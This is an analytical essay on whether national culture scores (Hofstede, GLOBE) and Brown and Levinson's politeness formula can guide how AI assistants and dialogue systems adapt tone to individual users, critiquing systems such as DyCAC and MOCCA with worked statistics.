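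The share of variation that lies between countries may also change over time. Greenfield (2013) argued that cities, communications technology and formal schooling increase differences within countries and reduce those between them, and that Fischer and Schwartz would probably have found different results decades earlier. This is plausible, but Hofstede's 4.2% comes from the IBM surveys, which ended in 1973, so the share between countries was already small by then, at least among those employees.

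### How often two people reverse the averages

A share of variance is easier to picture as a comparison between two people. The example below assumes that 10% of the variance is between countries, a compromise between Hofstede's 4.2%, which random error makes too low, and the 16–21% for sample averages, which is too high for individuals. It compares two countries whose averages are two between-country standard deviations apart. This is a wide gap, since only about one pair of countries in six would be at least that far apart if country averages followed a normal distribution. The example also assumes that individual scores within each country follow a normal distribution with the same spread.

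1. Set the total variance among individuals at 100, with 10 between countries and 90 within them. The standard deviations are the square roots, 3.16 between countries and 9.49 within each.
2. The two country averages are 2 × 3.16 = 6.32 points apart.
3. Pick one person at random from each country. The difference between them averages 6.32 points, with a standard deviation of √(90 + 90) = 13.42.
4. The average difference is therefore 6.32 / 13.42 = 0.47 standard deviations above zero. In a normal distribution, 68% of cases lie above that zero point, so the person from the higher country scores higher 68% of the time.
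5. The lower country's average is 6.32 / 9.49 = 0.67 standard deviations below the higher country's average. About 25% of the higher country's people score below it.

An assistant that treated the person from the higher country as the more deferential of the two would be wrong in almost one case in three. Guessing at random would be wrong in one case in two. The result is not very sensitive to the choice of 10%:

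| Variance between countries | Person from the higher country scores higher | People in the higher country below the lower country's average | Drop in typical error from knowing the country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2% | 62% | 34% | 2% |
| 10% | 68% | 25% | 5% |
| 20% | 76% | 16% | 11% |

The last column compares guessing a person's score from the average for everyone with guessing it from the average for their country. When differences between countries account for 10% of the variance, using the country average makes the typical error only 5% smaller.

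The 0 to 100 scale can make differences between countries look larger than they are. Venaik and Brewer object that people easily mistake the scores for percentages and that the formula stretches small differences in answers. Austria and Bangladesh, for example, are 69 points apart on power distance. Under the equation in Hofstede's current questionnaire, two countries would be that far apart if their average answers differed by less than 0.6 points on each of the four five-point questions. If individual answers have a standard deviation of one point, a random person from the higher-scoring country would give a more hierarchical answer to any one question than a random person from the other country about 66% of the time. The published scores come from older questions, so this calculation illustrates how the scale works and is not an estimate for Austria and Bangladesh.

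All these calculations depend on the assumption that each person has a position on the dimension and that the country score is the average of those positions. The correlations for uncertainty avoidance suggest that this assumption can fail.

### The charge of misuse

Brewer and Venaik (2012), in *On the misuse of national culture dimensions*, argue that Hofstede's and GLOBE's dimensions do not exist at the individual level, and that practitioners should not use the scores in decisions about individuals. They were writing for marketing researchers, but a writing assistant that picks a tone for one user is also making a decision about an individual.

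In a 2011 article, Hofstede and Minkov called Hofstede's dimensions "meaningless as descriptors of individuals" because the underlying variables correlated across nations but not across individuals or organisations. GLOBE's editors gave a similar warning. Brewer and Venaik reply that both projects still describe individuals, in their definitions as well as their findings. Hofstede's definition of individualism as the extent to which people feel independent is easy to read as describing individuals, since only an individual can feel independent.

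The warnings seem to have had little effect. Taras and colleagues observe that researchers often add a paragraph about the limitations of country scores and then use the scores anyway. A disclaimer in a system's documentation would be just as ineffective for the user in Dhaka if the software still looked up the score of 80.

It is not much safer to describe an office by its country's score than to describe a person that way. The manager in Dhaka, for example, may run an office where everyone writes bluntly. GLOBE asked similar questions about societies and organisations. Of its nine scales for how things are, seven were reliable by the usual standard for societies, but only two were for organisations. Of the nine for how things should be, seven were reliable for societies and none for organisations. *How much does national culture constrain organizational culture* also argues that organisations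 may have more room to differ from their surroundings than people usually recognise, particularly in countries where individuals' values vary widely.

McSweeney goes further, arguing that Hofstede, GLOBE and many of their followers treat national culture as the only cause of individual behaviour, which he calls the "ecological mono-deterministic fallacy". The surveys recorded people's answers, not their actions, so they cannot show that national values produce particular behaviour. Behaviour also varies widely within countries, from murder rates to how large British companies plan their budgets. Where behaviour is uniform, shared values may not be the cause. McSweeney argued in a 2009 paper that laws, institutions, coercion and contracts can also produce common behaviour. For example, drivers in Germany keep to the right because the law requires it, whatever they think about authority.

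The charge is only partly fair to Hofstede, who had already denied that a uniform national culture drives what people do. But he also described culture as mental programming, and he and his son wrote in a book that national values are "as hard as a country's geographic position", so McSweeney had reason to take such language literally.

The main problem with using a country score in a norm module is that it predicts individuals' preferences weakly. The dispute over causes matters less, because a rule can predict well without identifying a cause, as a barometer predicts rain. An accurate score would be a useful guide to individuals even if laws or wealth produced the connection.

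### The case for national averages

Defenders of national averages accept that individuals vary but argue that culture belongs to groups and should not be judged by how well it predicts individuals. Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues (2021), in *On "Nationology"*, compare national culture to a gravitational field that draws people towards a central tendency. Using World Values Survey data, they found that nations account for most of the variation in values once individuals' answers are averaged by town or region. Ethnic, linguistic, religious and demographic groups added very little to what nationality explained.

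Country can explain most of the variance among town averages even if it explains only 10% of the variance among individuals. Suppose a survey covers 100 people in each town, and towns in the same country differ only by chance. Averaging divides the variance within countries by 100, from 90 to 0.9, and leaves the variance between countries at 10. Country then accounts for 10 / 10.9, or 92%, of the variance among town averages, but a single person's values are no easier to predict.

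The same arithmetic helps explain why Taras and colleagues found that occupation mattered so much. Most towns have a mix of occupations, so the differences between lawyers and construction workers largely cancel out in a town's average. Taras and colleagues often used samples from a single occupation, which left those differences in place. Their result is closer to the situation of a writing assistant, which serves one lawyer or construction worker at a time.

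In *Comparative Culturology and Cross-Cultural Psychology*, Minkov, Vignoles and colleagues (2024) defend Hofstede's dimensions against the objection that their components do not correlate across individuals. They argue that Hofstede founded a field that compares societies, and that researchers create its dimensions to summarise differences between groups. On this view, a dimension doesn't need a counterpart in anyone's mind, and researchers should not test it with methods from individual psychology. This is a good answer to critics who reject the dimensions altogether, but it also confirms that a country's score on a dimension does not describe a user.

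Marieke de Mooij (2013), in *On the misuse and misinterpretation of dimensions of national culture*, agreed that the scores cannot predict a particular individual's behaviour, but considered it acceptable to say that a characteristic is more common or more likely in a country. A society with high uncertainty avoidance would have more people who like rules, more who want stable employment and more who feel stressed, though these need not be the same people. She compared individuals to the pieces of a jigsaw puzzle, which differ from one another but form a picture together.

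Venaik and Brewer used invented data for countries of fifteen people each to show that a higher national score doesn't guarantee more people with each associated characteristic. One country scores 4.07 on uncertainty avoidance and another scores 4.00, but the first has four strongly rule-oriented people and the second has five.

The example shows that exceptions are possible, but not that they are common. If the three components had equal weight and were correlated about as strongly as Hofstede found across countries, the country with the higher overall score would also have the higher average on any one component in about four out of five pairs. De Mooij's generalisation is therefore reasonable as a statement about countries. For estimating attitudes to rules, a module would still do better to use the question about rules than a score that combines it with stress and job stability.

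Some of the facts that matter to a norm module do belong to groups. Smith and Bond (2019) treat culture as a set of constraints that a group places on its members. These constraints can apply to people who don't share the values behind them. The user in Dhaka might dislike hierarchy and still need to write deferentially because the manager expects it. Taras and colleagues limit their conclusion to values, and allow that country may be the best available guide to language or customs. Forms of address could well vary less within a country than attitudes to power do. But a power distance score contains no data on forms of address, so this is an argument for collecting that data.

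### What an average can do in a norm module

A national average is most useful when one decision has to serve a whole country. A company that sends the same reminder to every customer in Bangladesh has to choose one wording, so it makes sense to ask what suits people there on average. A language model writes a new message for each user, so it doesn't have to choose one wording for everyone.

An average can also suggest what to test. McSweeney points out that some discoveries about diet and cancer began with comparisons between countries, which researchers then checked in studies at lower levels. A developer could likewise treat Bangladesh's score as a reason to test whether users in Dhaka prefer softer requests, and then base the wording on what those users choose.

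If a person's country is the only information a system has about them, the country average is the best available guess, provided that the dimension applies to individuals at all. But the guess should be cautious. When 10% of the variance lies between countries, even a country two between-country standard deviations above the world average is only 0.63 individual standard deviations above it. This supports a slight change of tone, not the full set of directives that a table attaches to a "high" country.

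A system also usually has some evidence about a person besides their country. Someone in Dhaka who uses an English-language writing assistant at work is likely to have more education than most residents of Bangladesh and a different kind of job. The way they ask for help also shows something of their style. Such evidence can easily outweigh a signal as weak as the country average, if the system allows it.

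If 10% of the variance in individual scores lies between countries, a hard rule could treat everyone as "high" in a country whose average is one between-country standard deviation above the overall average. About 45% of that country's people would fall in the top third of individuals worldwide, 33% in the middle third and 22% in the bottom third. The label would be wrong for more than half of them, and it would point the assistant in the wrong direction for those in the bottom third.

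## From a user to a country profile to an instruction

DyCAC, which Dai and colleagues presented in August 2026, infers a mixture of countries from the conversation to try to avoid giving everyone in a country the same label. The published description includes the prompts, the formulas and the full table of directives, so a reader can follow each decision that leads from a person to an instruction.

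### Guessing the countries

At each turn, a language model summarises the other party's latest message, including facts, the speaker's intent and emotion, and cultural cues. These cues include communication style (such as direct or hedging) and social tendencies (such as collectivism or awareness of hierarchy).

On the first turn, a prompt then tells the model to list the "most likely countries or regions of cultural origin". Dai and colleagues stress that the system doesn't infer a fixed cultural identity. The end result is indeed a blend, but the system gets there by guessing where the speaker comes from. Two more prompts give each country on the list a pair of numbers between 0 and 1:

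- The prior is how plausible it is that the speaker comes from that country, given the summary.
- The compatibility score is how naturally the dialogue fits a speaker from that country. This prompt includes the country's six Hofstede scores.

The system multiplies the two numbers for each country and divides by the total, so that the weights add up to 1:

qᵢ = πᵢ · ℓᵢ / Σⱼ πⱼ · ℓⱼ

where πᵢ is the prior for country i, ℓᵢ its compatibility score and qᵢ its weight. Countries with very low weights drop out, and the system averages the Hofstede scores of the rest by weight. On later turns, it prompts the model for countries to replace those it has dropped.

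Suppose the user in Dhaka is talking to DyCAC and only two countries remain. The priors and compatibility scores below are invented, but the power distance scores are Hofstede's.

| Country | Power distance | Prior | Compatibility | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 80 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.675 |
| United States | 40 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.325 |

The mixed score for power distance is 0.675 × 80 + 0.325 × 40 = 67.

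The multiplication resembles Bayes' rule, in which the prior reflects what one believed before seeing the evidence. But DyCAC's prior comes from a summary of the same dialogue that produces the compatibility score, so the same evidence can count twice. For example, a deferential phrase might lead the model to give Bangladesh 0.75 and the United States 0.5 on both prompts. Counting this evidence once gives weights of 60% and 40% and a power distance score of 64, while counting it twice gives 69% and 31% and a score of 68. DyCAC's cut-off for a high score is 65, so the double counting alone would change the instruction.

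Dai and colleagues report no test of whether the guessed countries match speakers' backgrounds. Their main benchmark, SOTOPIA, could hardly provide one, because the other party is a character played by the model Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### From a mixed score to a directive

The style estimate has weight λ in the final score. For this estimate, a prompt instructs the model to place the speaker between 0 and 100 on each dimension, where 50 means unclear or mixed, and to stay between 40 and 60 when the evidence is weak.

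If the user in Dhaka has said little so far, the style estimate for power distance may be 50. With a λ of 0.2, the final score is 0.8 × 67 + 0.2 × 50 = 63.6. This moves the user from high, where the mixed score of 67 would have put them, to medium. The directive therefore changes from one that begins "Show respect for hierarchy and preserve face" to "Be polite and respectful without sounding stiff." The paper doesn't state the value of λ, so 0.2 is only an illustration, but any value above about 0.12 would also lower the score to medium.

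Nothing the user said caused this change. The estimate of 50 meant that the model had little to go on, but the formula treats it just like a confident judgement that the user is average. The larger λ is, the more extreme the country mixture has to be to survive an uninformative estimate:

| Weight on the style estimate (λ) | Country mixture needed for "high" | Country mixture needed for "low" |
|---|---|---|
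| 0 | above 65 | below 35 |
| 0.2 | above 68.75 | below 31.25 |
| 0.5 | above 80 | below 20 |

With a λ of 0.5, even a user whom the system matched only to Bangladesh would get exactly 65, a medium score. Some pull towards the middle is sensible, because country averages predict individuals weakly. But a fixed λ gives the style estimate the same weight after one message as after twenty, even though the estimate should be far more reliable after twenty.

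Near a cut-off, weak evidence can also switch a directive on and off. If the style estimate rises from 50 to 60 on the next turn, the final score goes from 63.6 to 65.6 and the directive for high power distance comes back. Both estimates are within the prompt's range for weak evidence. With two cut-offs on each of six dimensions, this can happen at twelve points, and the paper gives no reason for putting the cut-offs at 35 and 65.

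### What the countries add

DyCAC starts with evidence about how someone talks and ends with an instruction about how to talk to them, so it isn't obvious why it needs countries in between. Dai and colleagues give the example of a message that emphasises personal autonomy and direct decisions, which would shift weight towards countries such as the United States. If the United States became the only country in the mixture, and the style estimate had no weight, its scores on the Hofstede website would produce these directives:

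| Dimension | US score | Level | Directive, in brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power distance | 40 | Medium | Be polite without being stiff |
| Individualism | 91 | High | Stress personal choice and benefit |
| Masculinity | 62 | Medium | Balance empathy with progress |
| Uncertainty avoidance | 46 | Medium | Be clear but flexible |
| Long-term orientation | 26 | Low | Focus on near-term payoff |
| Indulgence | 68 | High | Be relaxed, warm and expressive |

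The directive on individualism suits the message. But the directive to be plain and direct applies only to power distance scores below 35, so it wouldn't apply to this speaker, who is direct. The speaker would instead get a warm tone and an emphasis on quick results, which nothing in the message called for. Both come from the average scores of the United States, so this is the structure error again.

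The style estimate reduces the effect, and relying on it entirely, by setting λ to 1, would avoid borrowing traits from countries. That version would still use Hofstede's scales to describe individuals, which is a separate problem. Dai and colleagues don't report results for it, so it's unclear whether adding the country profiles makes the results better or worse than using the style estimate alone.

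### What the test results support

To see what produced the gain on SOTOPIA, Dai and colleagues removed one part of DyCAC at a time, using the model Qwen2.5-7B.

| Version | Overall | Relationship | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 3.56 | 3.24 | 5.65 |
| Full DyCAC | 3.80 | 3.33 | 6.11 |
| Without the cultural part | 3.61 | 2.98 | 5.69 |
| Without the summary of each message | 3.64 | 3.16 | 5.60 |
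| Without the memory | 3.65 | 3.23 | 5.90 |

Removing the cultural part lowers the score by 0.19 points, but removing the summary lowers it by 0.16 and removing the memory lowers it by 0.15. These losses add up to 0.50, about twice the total gain of 0.24, so the parts must depend on one another and the gain can't be divided among them. The paper marks the losses in relationship and knowledge when the cultural part is removed as statistically significant, but not the loss in the overall score.

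The comparison with a single country has a similar limit. The CEDAR results also include CulturalDebate, a method in which two language models discuss a question before answering, without using a table of country scores.

| Method | Gemma3-12B, images | Gemma3-12B, text | Qwen3.5-35B, images | Qwen3.5-35B, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 29.99 | 31.40 | 31.50 | 37.12 |
| Single country | 34.99 | 41.15 | 36.88 | 40.77 |
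| CulturalDebate | 36.28 | 41.35 | 36.96 | 41.53 |
| Full DyCAC | 37.55 | 41.90 | 37.41 | 41.82 |

CulturalDebate did slightly better than the single-country version in every column. Most of the improvement over the plain model therefore doesn't require Hofstede's scores, and multi-step prompting about culture may be enough to produce it. The full method's lead over CulturalDebate is only 0.3 to 1.3 points. If the scores are percentages of correct answers, differences of half a point on the 2,800 items with images could easily be due to chance.

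To check whether the country scores matter, researchers could reassign them at random, so that Austria might receive Bangladesh's, and rerun the same tests. If DyCAC still scored about 3.80 on SOTOPIA, the content of Hofstede's table would have contributed nothing. A simpler control would give every conversation the medium directives, which are mostly sound advice for talking to anyone. Dai and colleagues report neither control.

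### When the leading country keeps changing

In 70.4% of the SOTOPIA conversations, the country with the largest weight changed more than twice. DyCAC improved the plain model's performance by 0.086 in these conversations and by 0.049 in the rest. Dai and colleagues conclude that adapting to cultural shifts helps most where shifts are frequent.

But a person's cultural background doesn't change three times in one conversation, while their aims and way of talking do. The paper's example is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two suspects must each decide whether to betray the other. The other party begins by pointing out that "one goes free", and the system gives more weight to individualist countries like the United States. Later the other party sounds wary of uncertainty and then cooperative, and the mixture moves towards collectivism. Yet anyone explaining a Prisoner's Dilemma has to mention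 who goes free, so the system has mistaken a feature of the situation for a cultural trait.

The larger gain in the high-shift conversations isn't conclusive either. It is the difference between the plain model and all of DyCAC, including the memory, which might help more in complicated conversations. Longer conversations also give the leading country more chances to change.

However, a change in the top-weighted country can have little effect on the score. If Bangladesh's weight falls from 51% to 49% and the United States takes the lead, the mixed power distance score drops by only 0.8 points. The 70.4% figure shows that the system's estimates of where people come from are unstable, but not that its directives change greatly.

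Dai and colleagues would accept much of this description. They argue that people adapt their communication to the other party, the goal and the balance of power, and that a fixed national label misses this. They treat the countries as reference points and the directives as soft signals about framing, and they acknowledge that Hofstede's dimensions describe whole countries and miss subcultures. This is a good defence against the charge that DyCAC stereotypes people by nationality, but it does less to justify using national scores at all, because a system could track momentary style without naming a country.

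The directives affect what the system argues for as well as how it frames its arguments. The planner receives them in the same prompt that tells it to choose a tactic, such as probing, conceding or setting a boundary. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the system's strategy moved from stressing personal benefit to proposing cooperation.

### Asking where someone has lived

*Knowing What a User Likes* (Reinecke and Bernstein, 2013) describes and tests an older system, MOCCA, a to-do list application that adapts its layout, colours and help functions to the user. At registration, users enter where they live now, where else they have lived, and how long they have lived in each place. MOCCA then weights each country's Hofstede scores by the share of the user's life spent there.

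Weighting each country's score by the years a person has lived there handles some people much better than an account setting. For example, Norway's power distance score is 31 and Bangladesh's is 80. A 35-year-old Norwegian engineer who has spent the last two years in Dhaka would score (33 × 31 + 2 × 80) / 35, or about 34. A module that read only the current country would use 80.

MOCCA also sets its cut-offs differently. It counts a score as medium if it is within 10 points of the world average, which is 55 for power distance. A score of 40 is therefore low in MOCCA but medium in DyCAC. Comparing countries with an average suits Hofstede's scores better than using a fixed cut-off, but the category still changes suddenly. Someone who moved from Dhaka to Vienna at 25 would go from high to medium after about seven years, when their weighted score fell to 65.

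Reinecke and Bernstein acknowledge that the weighting is a simplification, since childhood may matter more than later years. They tried adding the parents' nationalities with a weight of 25%, which changed the interface for 7 of 30 participants and made the predictions worse for six of those seven. A plausible refinement can therefore reduce accuracy, though seven people are too few to show that parents' nationalities don't matter.

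To test the rules, Reinecke and Bernstein had 105 people build their preferred interface on paper, choosing among three versions of each element. They compared these choices with MOCCA's predictions. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

| Participants | Number | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Multicultural | 30 | 61.0% |
| Thai | 30 | 60.8% |
| Swiss | 24 | 56.8% |
| Rwandan | 21 | 24.4% |

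The results for the first three groups are the best evidence in this literature that rules based on Hofstede's scores can predict what people choose. However, random guessing is a weak benchmark, and giving everyone the most popular version of each element would be a harder one to beat.

MOCCA's predictions for the Rwandan participants were worse than chance. Hofstede had no score for Rwanda, so MOCCA used the one for East Africa. The studies behind the rules had also mostly compared Europeans, Americans and Asians. Rwanda and Thailand have similar profiles on most dimensions, but their participants differed significantly on five of the eight elements. MOCCA predicted a colourful interface for both groups, which was right for 87% of the Thai participants and 10% of the Rwandans.

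People from the same country tended to agree with one another. When Reinecke and Bernstein had MOCCA learn from the majority's choices in each country, its accuracy rose to 54.2% for Rwandans and by about 4 or 5 points for Thai and Swiss participants. The participants were all university students or similarly educated, which probably made them more alike. Still, knowing that people were from Rwanda helped predict their preferences, even though Rwanda's Hofstede scores did not.

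Reinecke and Bernstein also tested MOCCA with working software in *Improving Performance, Perceived Usability, and Aesthetics with Culturally Adaptive User Interfaces*. They asked 41 people of 25 nationalities, all living in Switzerland, to complete the same kinds of task with two versions of the application, one adapted to the participant and one that MOCCA would give an American. Participants were 22% faster and made 69% fewer errors with the adapted version. Overall, 66% preferred the adapted version and 29% preferred the American one.

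These large benefits don't show that each person needed their own version. The American interface used few colours because the United States had an individualism score of 91, and participants often praised the colours of their adapted version. Reinecke and Bernstein accept that people might have liked another participant's adapted version just as much. Westerners preferred their adapted versions nearly as often (68%) as Asians and Latin Americans did (74%), even though the Westerners' versions should have been closer to the American one. Giving participants one another's interfaces would have been equivalent to shuffling DyCAC's country scores.

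### Simulated people with country scores

Researchers who simulate societies have used Hofstede's dimensions for longer than chatbot designers have. Gert Jan Hofstede, Catholijn Jonker and Tim Verwaart built artificial traders whose choice of partners, bargaining and trust depended on the dimensions. In their model of power distance, a trader's behavior depended on whether the other trader had higher or lower status. John Mc Breen and colleagues treated the dimensions as sources of metanorms, general rules about how to treat other people that influence how an agent applies more specific norms. The rules in both designs account for the relationship between two people, which DyCAC's table leaves out.

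The main objection to this line of work came from within the field. *Enabling Generative, Emergent Artificial Culture* (Kochanowicz, Tan and Thalmann, 2013) argued against "direct hardcoding" of Hofstede's dimensions in agents. Kochanowicz and his colleagues considered a dimension such as collectivism a useful measure of a group, but thought that programming it into individual agents oversimplifies culture and prevents culture from emerging from their interactions. They argued that researchers should instead give agents habits, emotions and ideas about roles, let them interact, and then measure the group's dimensions from what its members do.

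This is a strong objection to using such simulations as evidence. If a programmer makes agents defer because their society has a high power distance score, their deference can't confirm anything about power distance. The objection matters less for a writing assistant, which only has to respond well, not explain where culture comes from.

The alternative doesn't guarantee fewer stereotypes, either. Kochanowicz and colleagues removed Hofstede's numbers but wrote the assumptions about a group by hand. To demonstrate their approach, they built a character called "Ahmed the friendly jihadist", with 40 habits and about 400 connections, who becomes aggressive when he thinks his religion or honour is under threat.

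In *Cross-Cultural Simulation of Citizen Emotional Responses to Bureaucratic Red Tape*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave language models the roles of people in Germany, Hong Kong and mainland China. To account for differences among people of the same country, they treated each Hofstede score as an average, assumed a standard deviation and drew a separate set of scores for each simulated person. They put these scores into a prompt along with a job, personality traits and political attitudes.

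Varying scores within a country is more realistic than giving everyone the same score, but the result depends on the size of the assumed spread, which the paper doesn't give. A realistic spread may not fit on Hofstede's 0-to-100 scale. Power distance scores have a standard deviation of roughly 20 points across countries. If 10% of the variance lies between countries, the standard deviation within each country would be three times as large, or about 60 points. Nearly half of the simulated people drawn around Bangladesh's score of 80 would then fall off the scale. A spread small enough to keep nearly all of them on it would make them much more alike than the 10% figure implies.

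The simulated people learned that they would receive extra money for taking part in an experiment, either immediately or after waiting at least 30 days and filling in another form. Ni and colleagues compared the models' three strongest emotions with those of real participants, whose facial expressions earlier researchers had analysed. They divided the number of emotions on both lists by the total number of different emotions on the two lists, so one shared emotion gives 0.2 and three give 1. Real participants in Hong Kong showed no clear pattern for the models to match.

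| Model | Mainland China, without and with cultural profile | Germany, without and with cultural profile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.16, 0.18 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| GPT-5 | 0.20, 0.20 | 0.93, 1.00 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.42, 0.10 | 0.25, 0.50 |
| Qwen3-max | 0.20, 0.20 | 0.50, 0.50 |

The profiles made little difference in most cases. Gemini 3 Pro improved for Germany but became much worse for mainland China. Fear was among the three strongest emotions in real participants there, but no model reproduced it. The study used only one scenario. It also changed the language and personal details along with the Hofstede scores, so it can't isolate the effect of the scores.

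The sample prompts also show how easily errors in such a profile can go unnoticed. The prompts for mainland China and Hong Kong contain identical scores on all six dimensions, including 90.51 for power distance, a match that two separate random draws would almost never produce. The Hong Kong prompt also describes a passport application in Beijing. If the actual runs contained the same mistake, the simulation treated two places with different scores as one.

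### From a value to a way of speaking

Once a system has its scores, someone has to decide how they should affect its behaviour. Some designers leave this to the language model. *Towards a Unified User Modeling Language for Engineering Human Centered AI Systems* (Conrardy, Capozucca and Cabot, 2025) proposes a standard format for user profiles in which Hofstede's dimensions are fields from 0 to 100, alongside age, hobbies and disabilities. Its demonstration passes the whole profile to GPT-4o-mini with an instruction to tailor its answers. The paper's examples adapt exercise advice to an 80-year-old and to a man with paraplegia. These adaptations are easy to justify because age and paraplegia directly affect which exercises are possible. A power distance of 80 has no such obvious consequence, so the model has to supply one, and the developer can't see what rule it used.

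DyCAC's table has the advantage of being open to inspection, but comparing it with Reinecke and Bernstein's rules for MOCCA exposes a serious problem. For users with high power distance scores, DyCAC's directive is to phrase pushes as suggestions. MOCCA's rules list strict error messages for the same users, and friendly ones for users with low scores. Hofstede's work is cited in support of both systems' rules, yet they recommend nearly opposite tones.

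Each rule fits a different idea of what the software is. A person who accepts hierarchy might expect deference from software they see as a subordinate, but firm instructions from software they see as a teacher. Part of the reasoning behind MOCCA's rules came from classrooms. Hofstede had written that teachers in high power distance societies are supposed to set the next steps, and Reinecke and Bernstein inferred that users there might prefer fewer choices on the screen. That is a reasonable guess to test, but the power distance score doesn't show which role users assign to software.

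Even the link between a dimension and a design element has varied. The amount of visible structure on the screen depends on individualism in one account of MOCCA and on power distance in the other. The designers could change the link because the definitions of the dimensions don't mention screens, just as they don't mention the wording of requests.

Dai and colleagues say they based their directives on Hofstede's dimensions, but they cite no study in which people from countries with high power distance preferred suggestions to commands. Such a study would also have to consider who is speaking to whom. Accepting unequal power can mean that subordinates phrase their requests carefully, and also that bosses give orders without softening them. The user in Dhaka might want a tentative message for the manager and a blunt one for a trainee. DyCAC's table attaches the same directive to both, because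 a country's score doesn't show who has the higher rank.

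## The politeness formula as a program

Unlike a country score, Brown and Levinson's formula takes account of rank. It estimates how threatening an act is, and therefore how much politeness it needs, as

W = D(S,H) + P(H,S) + R

where S is the speaker and H the hearer. Spencer-Oatey (1996), in *Reconsidering power and distance*, quotes their definitions of the first two terms, which come down to this:

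- D is social distance, or how different the two people are for the purposes of the act. It is the same in both directions and often depends on how frequently they deal with each other.
- P is the hearer's power over the speaker, meaning how far the hearer can impose their own plans and self-image at the speaker's expense. The manager has this power over the user in Dhaka, but not the other way round.
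- R is how large an imposition the act is in the culture concerned.

In the theory, the speaker estimates all three. In a program, the developer usually sets the values, and also the scale.

Specialists don't agree on how to rate distance. Spencer-Oatey compared studies of language use and found that some rated it by how much people like each other, while others used how often they meet or how long they have known each other. Two teachers who have shared a course for ten years and dislike each other would be distant by the first definition but close by the other two. Some researchers also reverse the scale, so that a high D means a close relationship. If a developer copied their ratings without noticing the reversal, the program would be most formal with friends.

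### From a number to a sentence

In *Improvising Linguistic Style* (1997), Walker, Cahn and Whittaker were the first to turn the theory into a program, which they wrote for characters in interactive stories. Each pair of characters has a distance value and a power value, both from 0 to 50. R depends only on the type of act. It is 5 for accepting a request, 15 for giving information, 40 for refusing a request and 45 for asking someone to do something.

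The program adds the three numbers and looks up a strategy. To find the words, it uses a stored plan for each act, which lists what must be true beforehand, the steps, and the result. Each strategy draws on a different part of the plan. In a scene from *Casablanca*, Victor Laszlo orders two glasses of Cointreau from a waiter:

| Sum | Strategy | How the program builds the sentence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
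| 0–50 | Bald on record | States the step as a command | "Bring us two cointreaux." |
| 51–80 | Positive politeness | Assumes that the waiter wants to do it | "You'd like to bring us two cointreaux, wouldn't you?" |
| 81–120 | Negative politeness | Asks whether the waiter is able to do it | "Can you bring us two cointreaux?" |
| 121–150 | Off record | Observes that the result is missing | "We don't have two cointreaux yet." |

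If Laszlo and the waiter are old friends, with a distance of 4 and no power difference, the sum is 49 and Laszlo gives a plain order. At a distance of 6, the sum is 51 and he switches to positive politeness. A request adds 45 points by itself, and the limit for a plain order is 50, so hardly any two characters are close enough for one. Giving information can never score above 115, which is too low for a hint, so no character ever hints at bad news, however powerful the hearer. These effects come from the numbers Walker and colleagues chose for illustration, not from the theory. They ran the program on sample dialogues but did not test it with users.

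Researchers still use the politeness strategies with current models. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) applies them to language-model agents in social deduction games. People checked whether each rewrite used the intended strategy and preserved the message.

### What the sum assumes

Suppose a program rates each term in the formula from 1 to 5, and the user in Dhaka needs a copy of last month's sales figures. The user could ask a stranger of equal rank in another office, or a boss they have worked with for years.

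| Hearer | D | P | R | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger of equal rank | 4 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Familiar boss | 1 | 4 | 2 | 7 |

The program treats the two requests alike, though a person probably wouldn't. The stranger needs to know who is writing and why, while the boss knows both but may need a reason to put the request ahead of other work. Of the 125 possible combinations of ratings, 15 add up to 7, including a very large favour asked of a close friend (1 + 1 + 5).

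The sum also doesn't determine a strategy until someone picks the cut-offs. Converted to Walker and colleagues' scales, both requests score 50, the highest sum that still produces a plain order, "Send me last month's figures." If the scale were instead divided into four equal bands, both would fall in the second and get positive politeness.

Ratings like these are ordinal, so they rank relationships without measuring the gaps between them. Adding them treats every step as the same size, both within a scale and across scales, so one step of distance counts as much as one step of power. If the developer stretched the distance scale so that 4 became 5 and 5 became 6, everyone would stay in the same order on that scale, but the stranger's total would rise to 8 while the boss's stayed at 7.

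Adding the factors also rules out interactions between them. Making a favour one step bigger adds one point whether the hearer is a friend or a boss, although people may mind a big favour more when someone they barely know asks for it. Brown and Levinson offered the sum only as an approximation, as Abbaschian (2026) notes in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, but a program with fixed cut-offs acts on differences of a single point.

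*Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025) describes a family of newer politeness models in which the speaker trades off being accurate, making the listener feel good, and coming across as both kind and honest, instead of adding up threats. In such a model, a vague hint has the drawback that the listener learns less from it, and Brown and Levinson's sum has no term for that drawback.

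### An appointment system that responds to mood

André, Rehm and colleagues (2004), in *Endowing spoken language dialogue systems with emotional intelligence*, extended the formula at the universities of Augsburg and Ulm. They illustrated it with a spoken system for scheduling appointments. Distance, power and imposition each range from 0 to 1, and the system calculates

θ = E · (D + P + R) / 3

where E represents the user's emotional state. E is below 0.5 for a joyful user, between 0.5 and 1 for a calmly contented one, between 1 and 1.5 for a sad one, and between 1.5 and 2 for an angry one. Any result above 1 counts as 1. The cut-offs are at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75.

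In their example, the user has an appointment in Heidelberg and wants to fit in another in Stuttgart on the same day. Going to Stuttgart first would leave only 30 minutes there.

| User | D, P, R | E | θ | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is exploring options | 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 | 1 | 0.23 | "You would have at most 30 minutes." |
| Is exploring options, but irritated by earlier misunderstandings | 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 | 1.6 | 0.37 | Acknowledges the irritation, then mentions the 30 minutes |
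| Insists on Stuttgart first, in a good mood | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 | "Would it be ok if you had just 30 minutes in Stuttgart?" |
| Insists on Stuttgart first, and is upset | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 1.8 | 1 | Recommends Heidelberg first, without mentioning the 30 minutes |

The formula gives the angriest users the least informative answers. With E at 2 for these users, an average rating of just 0.375 is enough to trigger a hint. André and colleagues themselves warned that vague replies could make an annoyed user's mood worse.

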